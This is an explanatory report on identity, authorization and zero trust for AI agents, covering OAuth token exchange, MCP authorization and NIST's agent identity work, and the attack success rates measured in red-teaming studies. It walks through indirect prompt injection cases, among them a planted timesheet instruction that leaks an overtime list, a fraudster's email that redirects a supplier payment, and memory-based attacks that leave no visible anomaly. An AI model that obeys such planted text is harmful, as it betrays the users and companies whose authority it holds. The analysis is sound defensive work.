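A rule about location might have blocked much of the theft. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of network addresses. Larsen and colleagues list 20 addresses that the thieves used, and 18 of them were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A policy that checked addresses against Salesloft's list would have refused those requests, even with a valid token. Zero trust allows such a policy, since location can still be a reason to refuse access. The policy would not have been a complete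 defense, because the intruders had been inside Drift's own cloud environment and might have been able to send their queries from there. Shorter-lived tokens have the same limitation, because an intruder who stays inside can keep collecting new ones.

Attackers have used this method in other cases. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that attackers break into software vendors, steal keys and access tokens, and use them to get into the systems of the vendors' customers.

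### What makes it the same agent

A certificate needs a name, but it is unclear what the name should refer to for an AI agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, asks the public which facts are essential to an agent's identity, whether those facts should be fixed or change with each task, and whether the identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organization. It lists SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents. The planned project would begin with agents inside a company and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

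The *model version* of the agent that looks for overtime mistakes affects how well it reads timesheets, but thousands of other companies may use the same model for other things. Its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the company gives the model, distinguishes it from those other uses, but most people would still call it the overtime agent if someone added "ignore mistakes under $50" to the prompt. Its *tools* determine the damage it can do, since an agent that can only send email can't change a bank account. If it keeps a *memory*, such as a note that the warehouse manager prefers phone calls, it changes a little every time it works. The *instance* is one run, which an administrator needs to single out if it goes wrong while others are working properly. The *owner* is the company or person answerable for the agent.

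No single one of these is likely to serve every purpose, and access control needs at least two of them. 

An administrator must be able to stop a single instance of an agent, and another company that receives the agent's requests must know which owner is responsible for them. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing all of its model, prompt, tools and memory.

Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, include nearly all of this in their definition of an agent, which combines its identity credentials, memory, planning engine, tools and current security state. Memory matters to them because an attacker can plant an instruction there that stays dormant until a later event triggers it. They propose monitoring agents for departures from their normal behavior, and claim, based on a formal analysis, that their design limits the chance of such an attack succeeding.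 But they concede that it is hard to tell a compromised agent from one that has legitimately adapted.

An agent's behavior can vary even when everything about the agent is fixed. Suppose the overtime agent runs on Monday and Tuesday with the same model, prompt and tools, no memory and a valid certificate. Attestation would give the same result on both days. On Monday the agent reads a timesheet with the comment "stayed late for stocktaking" and emails the employee about a missing hour. On Tuesday it reads a comment with an instruction for payroll software to send the whole overtime list to an outside address, and it sends the list.

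Any text an AI agent reads may influence which tool call it makes next. Ordinary programs also respond to their input, but their programmers decide in advance what each field can affect. A payroll program pays an employee more when the hours go up, but nothing in the comment field can make it send an email.

### Attesting the model and its instructions

Some researchers want to extend attestation from the program to the model and its configuration. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose that each organization run its own certificate authority for its agents. The agent's identity token can list the approved model and tools, along with a hash of the approved system prompt. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. With each request, the machine running the agent sends a signed report of what it is running, and the receiving organization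 compares the report with the token.

They tested the idea in a simulation of eight universities' offices, using two of the eight organizations for the attacks. Each attack ran in five wordings on five models, three times each, and a panel of models judged whether the defenses had stopped it. The researchers added their checks one layer at a time, so the effect of attestation is visible separately:

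| Attack | Stopped before attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned one | 81% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| A document contains a hidden instruction | 52% | 52% |

The swapped model is the best argument for attestation. The substitute did the job normally, so only the comparison with the approved model revealed the swap.

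The 100% figures are unsurprising, because a program that compares two values will detect any difference between them. The experiment did not test the harder problem of getting a true value from somebody else's machine. The whole simulation ran in one process, without signed reports, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could send false reports. They released a separate software package that includes signed reports, but the results don't come from that package. The tool check compared only the names of the tool's module and function, so a poisoned tool that kept both names might have passed. When a company rents its model from a provider, the company's machine can identify the model it requested but can't inspect what the provider actually runs.

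Other proposals address parts of the same problem. According to Nguyen and Husain, OIDC-A adds facts about an agent's model and provider to an existing login standard, and BAID uses cryptographic proofs to show which program an agent runs. They also found no published measurements of how often attacks succeed against the enforcement in open-source tools for governing agents, including one from Microsoft. They were comparing competitors with their own work, for which they do report such measurements from a simulation.

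The last row of the table corresponds to the overtime agent's Tuesday run. Nguyen and Husain hid an instruction in a student's advising notes, and attestation made no difference because the model, tools and prompt were all approved. The result depended on the model. Two of the five models never resisted the instruction, while another resisted it 93% of the time. Adding a hash of the notes to the token would not solve this, because each student's notes are different and there is no approved version to compare them with.

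## Authenticated agents that follow the wrong instructions, 2020 to 2026

The overtime agent that emailed its list to an outside address had a valid certificate and an approved model, prompt and tools. Whoever planted the instruction had no access to the list, so they used a technique much older than language models and got a program with access to send it.

### The compiler and the billing file

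Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could use a compiler, a program that turns written code into a form the computer can run. They could name a file for its debugging notes, and the compiler would write them there. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. It stored these in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there.

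The billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write his debugging notes to that file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the notes replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write a customer's notes anywhere in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want them there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the notes was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

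Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and Tymshare, and no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. A program becomes a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them. The compiler's permission was also what security researchers call *ambient authority*, meaning that it applied to any request the compiler made, and the compiler didn't have to specify which permission it was using or for whom. Hardy doesn't use the term, but an online summary with the same title as his paper, *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*, applies it to the compiler.

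Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*. A capability identifies a file and permits whoever holds it to use that file. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he didn't have.

### NIST's warning in 2020

NIST SP 800-207, by Rose and colleagues, warns in section 5.7 that an attacker might trick the AI or other software agents that manage a company's security. This is the same risk Hardy described, in which a program does for an attacker what he isn't allowed to do himself. Rose and colleagues add that an agent may face a weaker login check than a person, such as an API key instead of a second authentication factor.

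They list the theft of an agent's credentials as a separate risk. A company can revoke a stolen key, as Salesloft did with the Drift tokens, but an attacker who tricks an agent doesn't need its key.

In a brief warning, Rose and colleagues wrote that an attacker could "theoretically" trick an agent, but they suggested no specific defense. They considered only agents that run the zero trust system itself. An agent that pays invoices was outside the section's scope, although an attacker could trick it in the same way.

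### Instructions and data in one stream

The language model in an AI agent receives one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned, such as an email or a web page. Software can label these parts, and developers train models to give some of them priority, but the model computes its output from the whole text. Prompt injection works because a planted instruction reaches the model in the same text as the user's request.

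The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the model's chat. In an indirect one, the attacker plants them in something the agent will read while working for somebody else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalizing this distinction.

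SQL injection is a similar attack. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website pastes the text from its search box into a database command. A visitor can then type SQL into the box, and the database will execute it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

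In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection can. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far. Training and labels can make it less likely to follow planted instructions, but it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

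In the post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls agent hijacking the latest form of an age-old problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The two posts agree on the cause, but a developer who reads only CAISI's description might expect someone to find an equivalent of the parameterized query, an expectation David C considers dangerous.

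He is not entirely consistent about how certain this is, writing in one place that developers "may never" fully solve the problem and in another that the risk can't be mitigated. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since nobody has proved that a future model couldn't keep instructions and data apart. For current models, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that labels and warnings in the prompt make attacks harder without removing the weakness.

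### The clerk's assistant

Suppose a clerk uses an AI agent to help pay a company's suppliers. The agent can read her mail, look up and edit supplier records, and schedule payments. It has its own certificate and only the permissions the work requires. The clerk tells it to go through the supplier mail and pay whatever is due.

A fraudster has sent her an email in the name of a printing firm, with an instruction to change the firm's bank details before paying its next invoice. If the model follows the instruction, the assistant makes these requests:

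| Step | Request | Authentication | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the morning's mail | Valid certificate | It may read the clerk's mailbox |
| 2 | Look up the printing firm | Valid certificate | It may read supplier records |
| 3 | Replace the firm's bank account number | Valid certificate | It may update supplier records |
| 4 | Schedule $8,200 for the firm's unpaid invoice | Valid certificate | The invoice is genuine and the sum is below the limit |
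| 5 | Email the clerk a list of payments | Valid certificate | It may write to the clerk |

The table would look the same if the printing firm really had changed banks. Attestation would confirm that the assistant is running its approved model and prompt. A contextual trust algorithm would have little evidence of fraud, because one edited record and one payment are normal for a morning's work. The fraudster has no account and never asks for access. He only sends an email, which anyone may do.

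Criminals send emails like this to human clerks as well, and zero trust can't stop a clerk who believes one, because her credentials are as genuine as the assistant's. The company relies on her judgment, and perhaps on a rule that she must phone the supplier at a number already on file. If it hands the work to an assistant, the model has to supply that judgment, and the fraudster's text targets the model.

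Authentication establishes that the request comes from the company's own assistant, and authorization establishes that the assistant may edit supplier records. Neither establishes on whose behalf the request is made, or why. The change in step 3 serves the fraudster, and so does the payment in step 4, although the clerk did want that invoice paid.

Hardy's compiler was easier to repair because its programmers knew which code needed whose authority. It needed Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging notes, and the programmers only lacked a way to declare this. The assistant uses the same code to process the clerk's instructions and the fraudster's. If the company made it declare whom it was acting for in step 3, it might well name the clerk. Capabilities might not help much either, because an assistant that has to keep supplier records up to date would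 hold a capability for the printing firm's record.

### How often the attacks succeed

The success rate depends on the model and on how hard the tester tries. In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. The agent encounters a planted instruction while doing a legitimate task, and the attack counts as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task.

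The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this particular model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on other tasks from the same office. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other settings, which simulate banking, travel and the messaging program Slack. The model had looked fairly safe at 11% because the existing attacks were not designed for it.

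Repeated attempts also help attackers. CAISI tested five attacks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting the user's files for ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

Dziemian and colleagues report a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make it mark an important deadline email as read. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack.

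Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. The researchers therefore treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems too generous to the models, since the rates include every failed attempt, even those by beginners, and a determined attacker can keep trying. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end of the competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were also particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

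A single percentage can therefore mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, but it did worse in other tests. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against the model in its browser product, with and without additional safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results against strong attacks in a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition.

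| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Browser agent with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Browser agent, model only | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, 100 attempts | 63% |

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 about 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, especially for 100 attempts, so the model probably resists some attacks consistently and is weak against others.

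The setting also makes a big difference to how often attacks succeed. Citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests), VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

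### The newest results

The best models improved during 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The browser result does not show that the problem is solved, because by the statistical rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with about 2% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. According to the same article, OpenAI had conceded in December that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

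In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, while indirect attacks, the kind the clerk's assistant faces, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so nearly 3% of indirect attacks still succeeded.

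Those are a developer's tests of its own products. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record launched in late 2026, compares models from many developers and keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

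So the choice of model matters a great deal to the clerk's company, although even the best rate might not be good enough for payments. If a fraudster emailed 1,000 companies that use the same assistant and succeeded at the 2.3% rate, he would redirect payments at about 23 of them. A real fraudster might succeed less often, since he knows less about each company than the testers knew about their scenarios, but emails cost him almost nothing.

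Some published rates are also wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* rescored the same test runs in two ways. The first method counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, and gave a success rate of 21.7%. The second also checked what the agent did with the tool, and gave 1.2%. By the first method, the clerk's assistant would fail whenever it paid anyone, even if the money went to the right account. The paper also describes a fault that can make models look safer than they are. The fault removed 91% of the planted texts before the agent could read them, but each one still counted as an attack.

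### Attacks that leave no trace in the agent's behavior

Zero trust relies on monitoring to catch misuse of valid credentials, so it matters whether a hijacked agent behaves oddly. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with two models each. Both agents keep a memory, so text planted in one session can influence a later one. Under indirect attacks, the agents adopted the attacker's chosen decision in 59% to 76% of eligible runs, depending on the agent and model. In 56% of eligible runs, an agent adopted the decision, finished its task and showed no anomaly.

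The study tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were already old at the time, so newer models may resist more often. But the last figure is a problem for any monitoring that looks for unusual behavior, because in most of these runs the agent delivered complete work with the attacker's decision in it. A reviewer who checked whether the clerk's assistant had paid every invoice on time would find nothing wrong.

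Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant used in many offices, has had the same weakness. Cross describes a 2025 vulnerability called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which an attacker could use indirect prompt injection to get data out of an organization without any action by the user.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability, so it shows only what an attacker could have done, and Cross gives no count of victims. It still illustrates an agent's authority being turned against its user more clearly than the Drift theft does, because the attack went through the language model and did not require stealing credentials. The Drift thieves stole tokens and could use them without the model. A stricter login would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the right user had already logged in.

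### What tighter permissions can do

Zero trust does offer some protection against such attacks. In January 2026, CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* listed least privilege and zero trust architecture among the measures that organizations already apply to agents. CAISI also asked how existing security practices might not suit agents, and requested information about harm from models that nobody has tampered with. Such harm became a practical concern later that year, when agents under test entered other organizations' systems.

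Least privilege limits the damage from a planted instruction. If the clerk's assistant could read supplier records but not edit them, the fraudster could not redirect the payment in this way. But somebody has to edit the records, and the company bought the assistant to save the clerk that kind of work.

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to decide whether they could accept the result. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the assistant couldn't edit supplier records while handling an outsider's email, because the outsider can't edit them.

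The rule would stop this fraud, but it would also block a lot of legitimate work, because genuine invoices also come from outside and no supplier has the right to schedule payments from the company's account. Under a strict reading, the assistant could read an invoice but would have to leave the payment to the clerk. A milder version might let it pay accounts already on file and ask the clerk to approve any new account number. That requires checking what each tool call does, which several defenses from 2025 and 2026 attempt.

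It also requires information that an ordinary access request doesn't contain. In step 3, the policy engine receives the assistant's identity, the name of the supplier record and the new account number, but nothing to show that the number came from a stranger's email.

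## How an agent shows that it acts for a user, 2025 to 2026

When the clerk's assistant replaced the printing firm's account number, its certificate identified the assistant but not the clerk. An application needs the user's identity to give different users of the assistant different access, and it needs the assistant's identity to distinguish the assistant's changes from the user's. Since 2025, standards bodies and software companies have been adapting login standards so that one request can identify both.

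### Impersonation and delegation

The clerk could give the assistant her password. That would be *impersonation*, in which an agent acts with the user's own credentials and nobody can tell the agent from the user. In *delegation*, the agent acts under its own identity, and each request also records whose authority the agent is using. Some companies take another shortcut and let the agent work through a shared service account with broad permissions.

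The difference matters when somebody reads the audit log, the record of who did what. Suppose the company discovers the fraud a week later:

| How the assistant got access | Entry in the log (invented) |
|---|---|
| Impersonation | 10:02, clerk-17 changed the account number of supplier 0388 |
| Shared service account | 10:02, finance-service changed the account number of supplier 0388 |
| Delegation | 10:02, clerk-assistant, acting for clerk-17, changed the account number of supplier 0388 |

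The first entry records that the clerk redirected the money herself. She can't prove otherwise, and a dishonest clerk could make the same change and blame the assistant. The second entry is no better because, as Biometric Update's opinion piece *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* points out, when an agent borrows a powerful shared account, nothing records who wanted the change or whether anyone approved it. With the third entry, investigators know where to look and the company can switch off the assistant without locking out the clerk, but the entry doesn't show whether she asked for the change.

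NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reports that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common, though it offers no figures. The post adds that an agent can impersonate its user without being given a password. If a clerk runs an assistant on her laptop under her own account, the computer treats its commands as hers.

### OAuth from consent to expiry

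OAuth, the standard behind the scheduling app's access to the sales manager's calendar, already avoids sharing passwords. For the clerk's assistant, it would work like this:

1. The assistant's software sends the clerk's browser to the company's *authorization server*, the service that issues tokens, with a list of the access it wants.
2. The clerk signs in there, so the assistant never receives her password. A *consent* screen lists the access, and she approves it.
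3. The authorization server sends her browser back with a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token.
4. The software attaches the token to each request it sends to the supplier records application.
5. The application checks that the company's authorization server issued the token and that the request stays within its limits.

The *scope* is the kind of access the token allows, such as reading supplier records but not changing them. The *audience* is the application that should accept the token, so the payment system should refuse a token meant for the supplier records system. The *expiry* is the time after which no application should accept the token.

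These limits are useful, but they depend on what the company writes into them. If the only scopes are "read" and "update", the clerk can't let the assistant correct a phone number without also letting it change a bank account. An access token may expire after an hour, but a refresh token can keep the connection alive for months after one click. In that time, the company might give the assistant new tools, changing its abilities while its level of trust and authorization stays the same. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, calls this "identity drift" in a risk list described in Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

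An ordinary access token can also include the ID of the application that requested it. A log that records this ID would show that software was involved, but the ID may refer to a product that the whole company uses, and it doesn't record what happens if the assistant passes work to another agent.

### A token that names the user and the agent

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, also known as RFC 8693, is a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It lets software trade one token for another. The assistant sends the authorization server the clerk's token, a token of its own and the name of the application it wants to use. If the company's rules allow this assistant to act for this clerk, the server issues a new token. Its contents might look like this (the example is invented and leaves out the server's signature):

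```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "supplier-records",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": { "sub": "clerk-assistant" },
  "scope": "suppliers.read suppliers.update",
  "iat": 1793613600,
  "exp": 1793613900
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the company's authorization server, and the audience (`aud`) is the supplier records application. The subject (`sub`) is the clerk, and the actor (`act`) is the assistant. The last two numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970. The server issued this token at 10:00 UTC on November 2, 2026, and it expires five minutes later.

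The records application can now apply rules to both parties. It might let the clerk change account numbers when she signs in herself but refuse the same change when an actor is present. That rule would have stopped the fraud, although the clerk would have to make every genuine change by hand.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee delegation, because RFC 8693 also allows impersonation. If the server leaves out the `act` field, the application receives a token that identifies only the clerk. The standard also lets each organization decide which agents may act for which users.

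### Finer permissions and stolen tokens

The scope in the example token covers every supplier and every field in a supplier's record. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the assistant request permission to schedule one payment of $8,200 to the printing firm's account ending in 4471, instead of a general right to schedule payments. The authorization server can write those details into the token, and the payment system can refuse any payment that doesn't match them.

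A token that permits one specific payment helps only if the payment details are right. If an assistant takes the account number from a fraudster's email, and a clerk approves the request without checking the number against the one on file, the token permits payment to the fraudster. But if the company's own software fills in the number from the supplier record, and the assistant can't edit that record, text in an email can't change the number.

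Most access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever presents them, so thieves were able to use the stolen Drift tokens. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private key. The assistant's software creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the time and the address it is contacting. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't produce that signature.

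Fisher and Galluzzo write that DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft. It protects less against an intruder who controls the machine, because he may be able to copy the key or have the software sign requests. It does not protect against the printing firm's fake email, since the real assistant makes the resulting requests with its own key.

*Transaction tokens* are for tasks that pass through several services. A central service issues a short-lived token when a task enters the company's systems. The token contains the user's identity and details of the transaction, such as the supplier and the amount, and each service passes it to the next. A service that needs less access can request a narrower version, but no service should be able to widen it. The design applies within one *trust domain*, meaning systems that rely on the same authority to verify identities.

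### A chain of three agents

An assistant may hand parts of its work to other agents. Suppose the clerk's assistant has an invoice checker compare the printing firm's invoice with the original order. The invoice is a scanned image, so the checker has a document reader, run by an outside accounting firm, extract the text.

| Step | With a new, narrower token each time | With common shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
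| The assistant opens supplier records | Clerk, through the assistant. May read and update records for five minutes | The same |
| The assistant calls the invoice checker | Clerk, through the assistant and checker. May read one order and one invoice | The assistant passes on its own token, so the checker can update every supplier's record |
| The checker calls the document reader | Clerk, through all three agents. May open one image | The checker lends the reader its service account, so the reader can open every invoice, and the log no longer names the clerk |

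The shortcuts widen authority in two places. The checker can edit records, although it only has to compare two documents. The reader can open invoices that the clerk herself may not be allowed to see. An attacker who plants an instruction in the scanned image would then have access to far more than that one image.

Token exchange can produce the middle column but doesn't require it. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier agents, nested inside the `act` field. Whether the new token is narrower than the old one depends on the authorization server's rules. The standard also requires applications to base access decisions only on the user and the current agent, and to treat the earlier agents as information. The company can therefore see afterward that the document reader took part, but an application that follows the standard can't refuse a payment for that reason.

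The outside accounting firm adds a further complication because it has its own authorization server and rules. IETF drafts address parts of this problem. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets an employer's login service vouch for a user to another company's authorization server, so she doesn't have to approve each connection. Another group of drafts, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), covers identities for programs that call each other across systems. Fisher and Galluzzo count both among emerging standards that build on OAuth and SPIFFE. Neither is specific to AI agents, and the employer and the accounting firm still have to agree to trust each other.

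Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* raises the further problem that an agent may act for several people within a single task. The clerk's assistant might prepare one report for her and her manager, who have different permissions. The `sub` field can identify only one user. If the assistant uses the manager's access and sends them both the report, the clerk sees data she is not permitted to see, even though every request was valid.

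SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) tells NIST that OAuth, SPIFFE and related standards don't fully cover delegation chains. SpruceID prefers digital credentials that an agent carries in a wallet, each granting a limited ability that ultimately comes from a person or organization. The company sells such credentials and so has an interest in their adoption, but the gaps in token exchange support its criticism of the existing standards. It also suggests that NIST compare the two approaches in one demonstration, which would be more informative than a vendor's opinion.

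### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools, and an *MCP client* is the part of the agent's software that calls them. According to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, Anthropic created the protocol and in 2025 donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

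The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for authorization, and its June 2025 revision made the rules stricter. The revision classified MCP servers as OAuth *resource servers*, which accept tokens issued by a separate authorization server, and required clients to state which server they want a token for.

Suppose the clerk connects her assistant to a currency converter that a criminal runs. If the assistant's token had no audience, the converter could present it to the supplier records application. Under the new rule, the assistant asks for a token for the converter only, and the records application should refuse that token, provided it checks the audience.

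In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol added another way for clients to find the right authorization server (*Key Changes*, 2025). A larger revision followed on July 28, 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six refinements to authorization and why they matter. A typical deployment can involve a user, several clients and servers, more than one authorization server and the databases behind them, possibly in different organizations.

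One refinement requires clients to check which authorization server sent a reply, so that a malicious server can't pass off its reply as another server's. The revision also discourages *dynamic client registration*, in which an unknown application automatically registers itself with an authorization server. The preferred method, based on an IETF draft, is for the application to publish a description of itself that the authorization server can look up. These two details come from Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, a press text for a German software company.

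The same text reports a measurement by researchers at Fudan University in China, published in May 2026. They found 7,973 MCP servers on the open internet, and 3,233 of them, about 41%, offered their tools without any authentication. Some of those tools may be harmless, such as a public weather service. The researchers also examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. In 96.6% of them, the flaws involved dynamic client registration. These were the servers the team could test, so they may not be typical, but the result suggests that many operators struggle to follow even the older rules.

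The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), every request contains the client information that the two sides used to exchange once at the start, and clients should identify themselves each time. The change is mainly meant to let any of a company's servers answer a request, though it resembles the way zero trust makes a decision on each request. The server still has to check the token, because the name a client gives in its request isn't a credential.

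### NIST's identity project

NIST is planning a project to show how companies can apply these standards to agents. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public how an agent should prove its authority and how to handle work "on behalf of" a user. They also asked questions that OAuth doesn't answer.

One problem is how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. If a printing firm's invoice doesn't match the order, a clerk's AI assistant may have to look up a delivery note in the warehouse system. The company could grant that access in advance, but the assistant would then have it every day and need it only twice a month. Or the company could have the assistant stop and ask for access when it needs it.

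An agent could convey the intent of its actions by attaching a reason to each request, such as "supplier has changed banks". But the model that chose the action also writes the reason, so if a fraudster's email has deceived the model, the stated reason will be false too. A stated reason is useful to an auditor and may expose an obvious mismatch, but it is weak evidence of what the user wanted.

Booth and colleagues also ask what happens when an agent combines data. The clerk may be allowed to see each department's total wages and its number of employees. If a department has only one employee, the assistant can combine the two figures and tell her that person's salary, which she shouldn't know, even though each request passes its check.

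The comment period ended on April 2. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on what NIST learned from the comments, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NCCoE, the NIST center in charge, announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* attributes the change to a September 2026 executive order on the terms federal agencies use.

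The project's next publication, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), appeared on October 27. According to Biometric Update, its ten tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The tenets also distinguish what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet all ten tenets, and plans to test the tenets in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide.

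### What a valid grant leaves open

Fisher and Galluzzo argue in their post that most of the trouble with agents comes from old mistakes, such as shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access. Identity specialists have spent decades learning to avoid these, so Fisher and Galluzzo want future agent protocols to build on existing identity standards. The Drift theft, which required only stolen tokens, supports their argument.

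Readers of the post replied that the harder problem begins after a company has followed this advice. One wrote that authorization happens at one point in time, but an agent may then switch tools, find other data or delegate to another agent. The company may lose track of whether the work still serves its original purpose, even if it knows every identity and every grant is valid. Another wrote that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies wants a system to establish authority for each consequential action separately, and to block the action if it can't.

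A commenter from the company Hushmesh objected to the foundation of this approach, because an agent depends on the staff, servers and keys of the organization that runs it, and another company that accepts the agent's requests has to trust all of these without seeing them. These dependencies add up when agents from several organizations work together. In the chain of three agents, the clerk's company would rely on how the accounting firm protects its keys, although no field in a token describes that protection.

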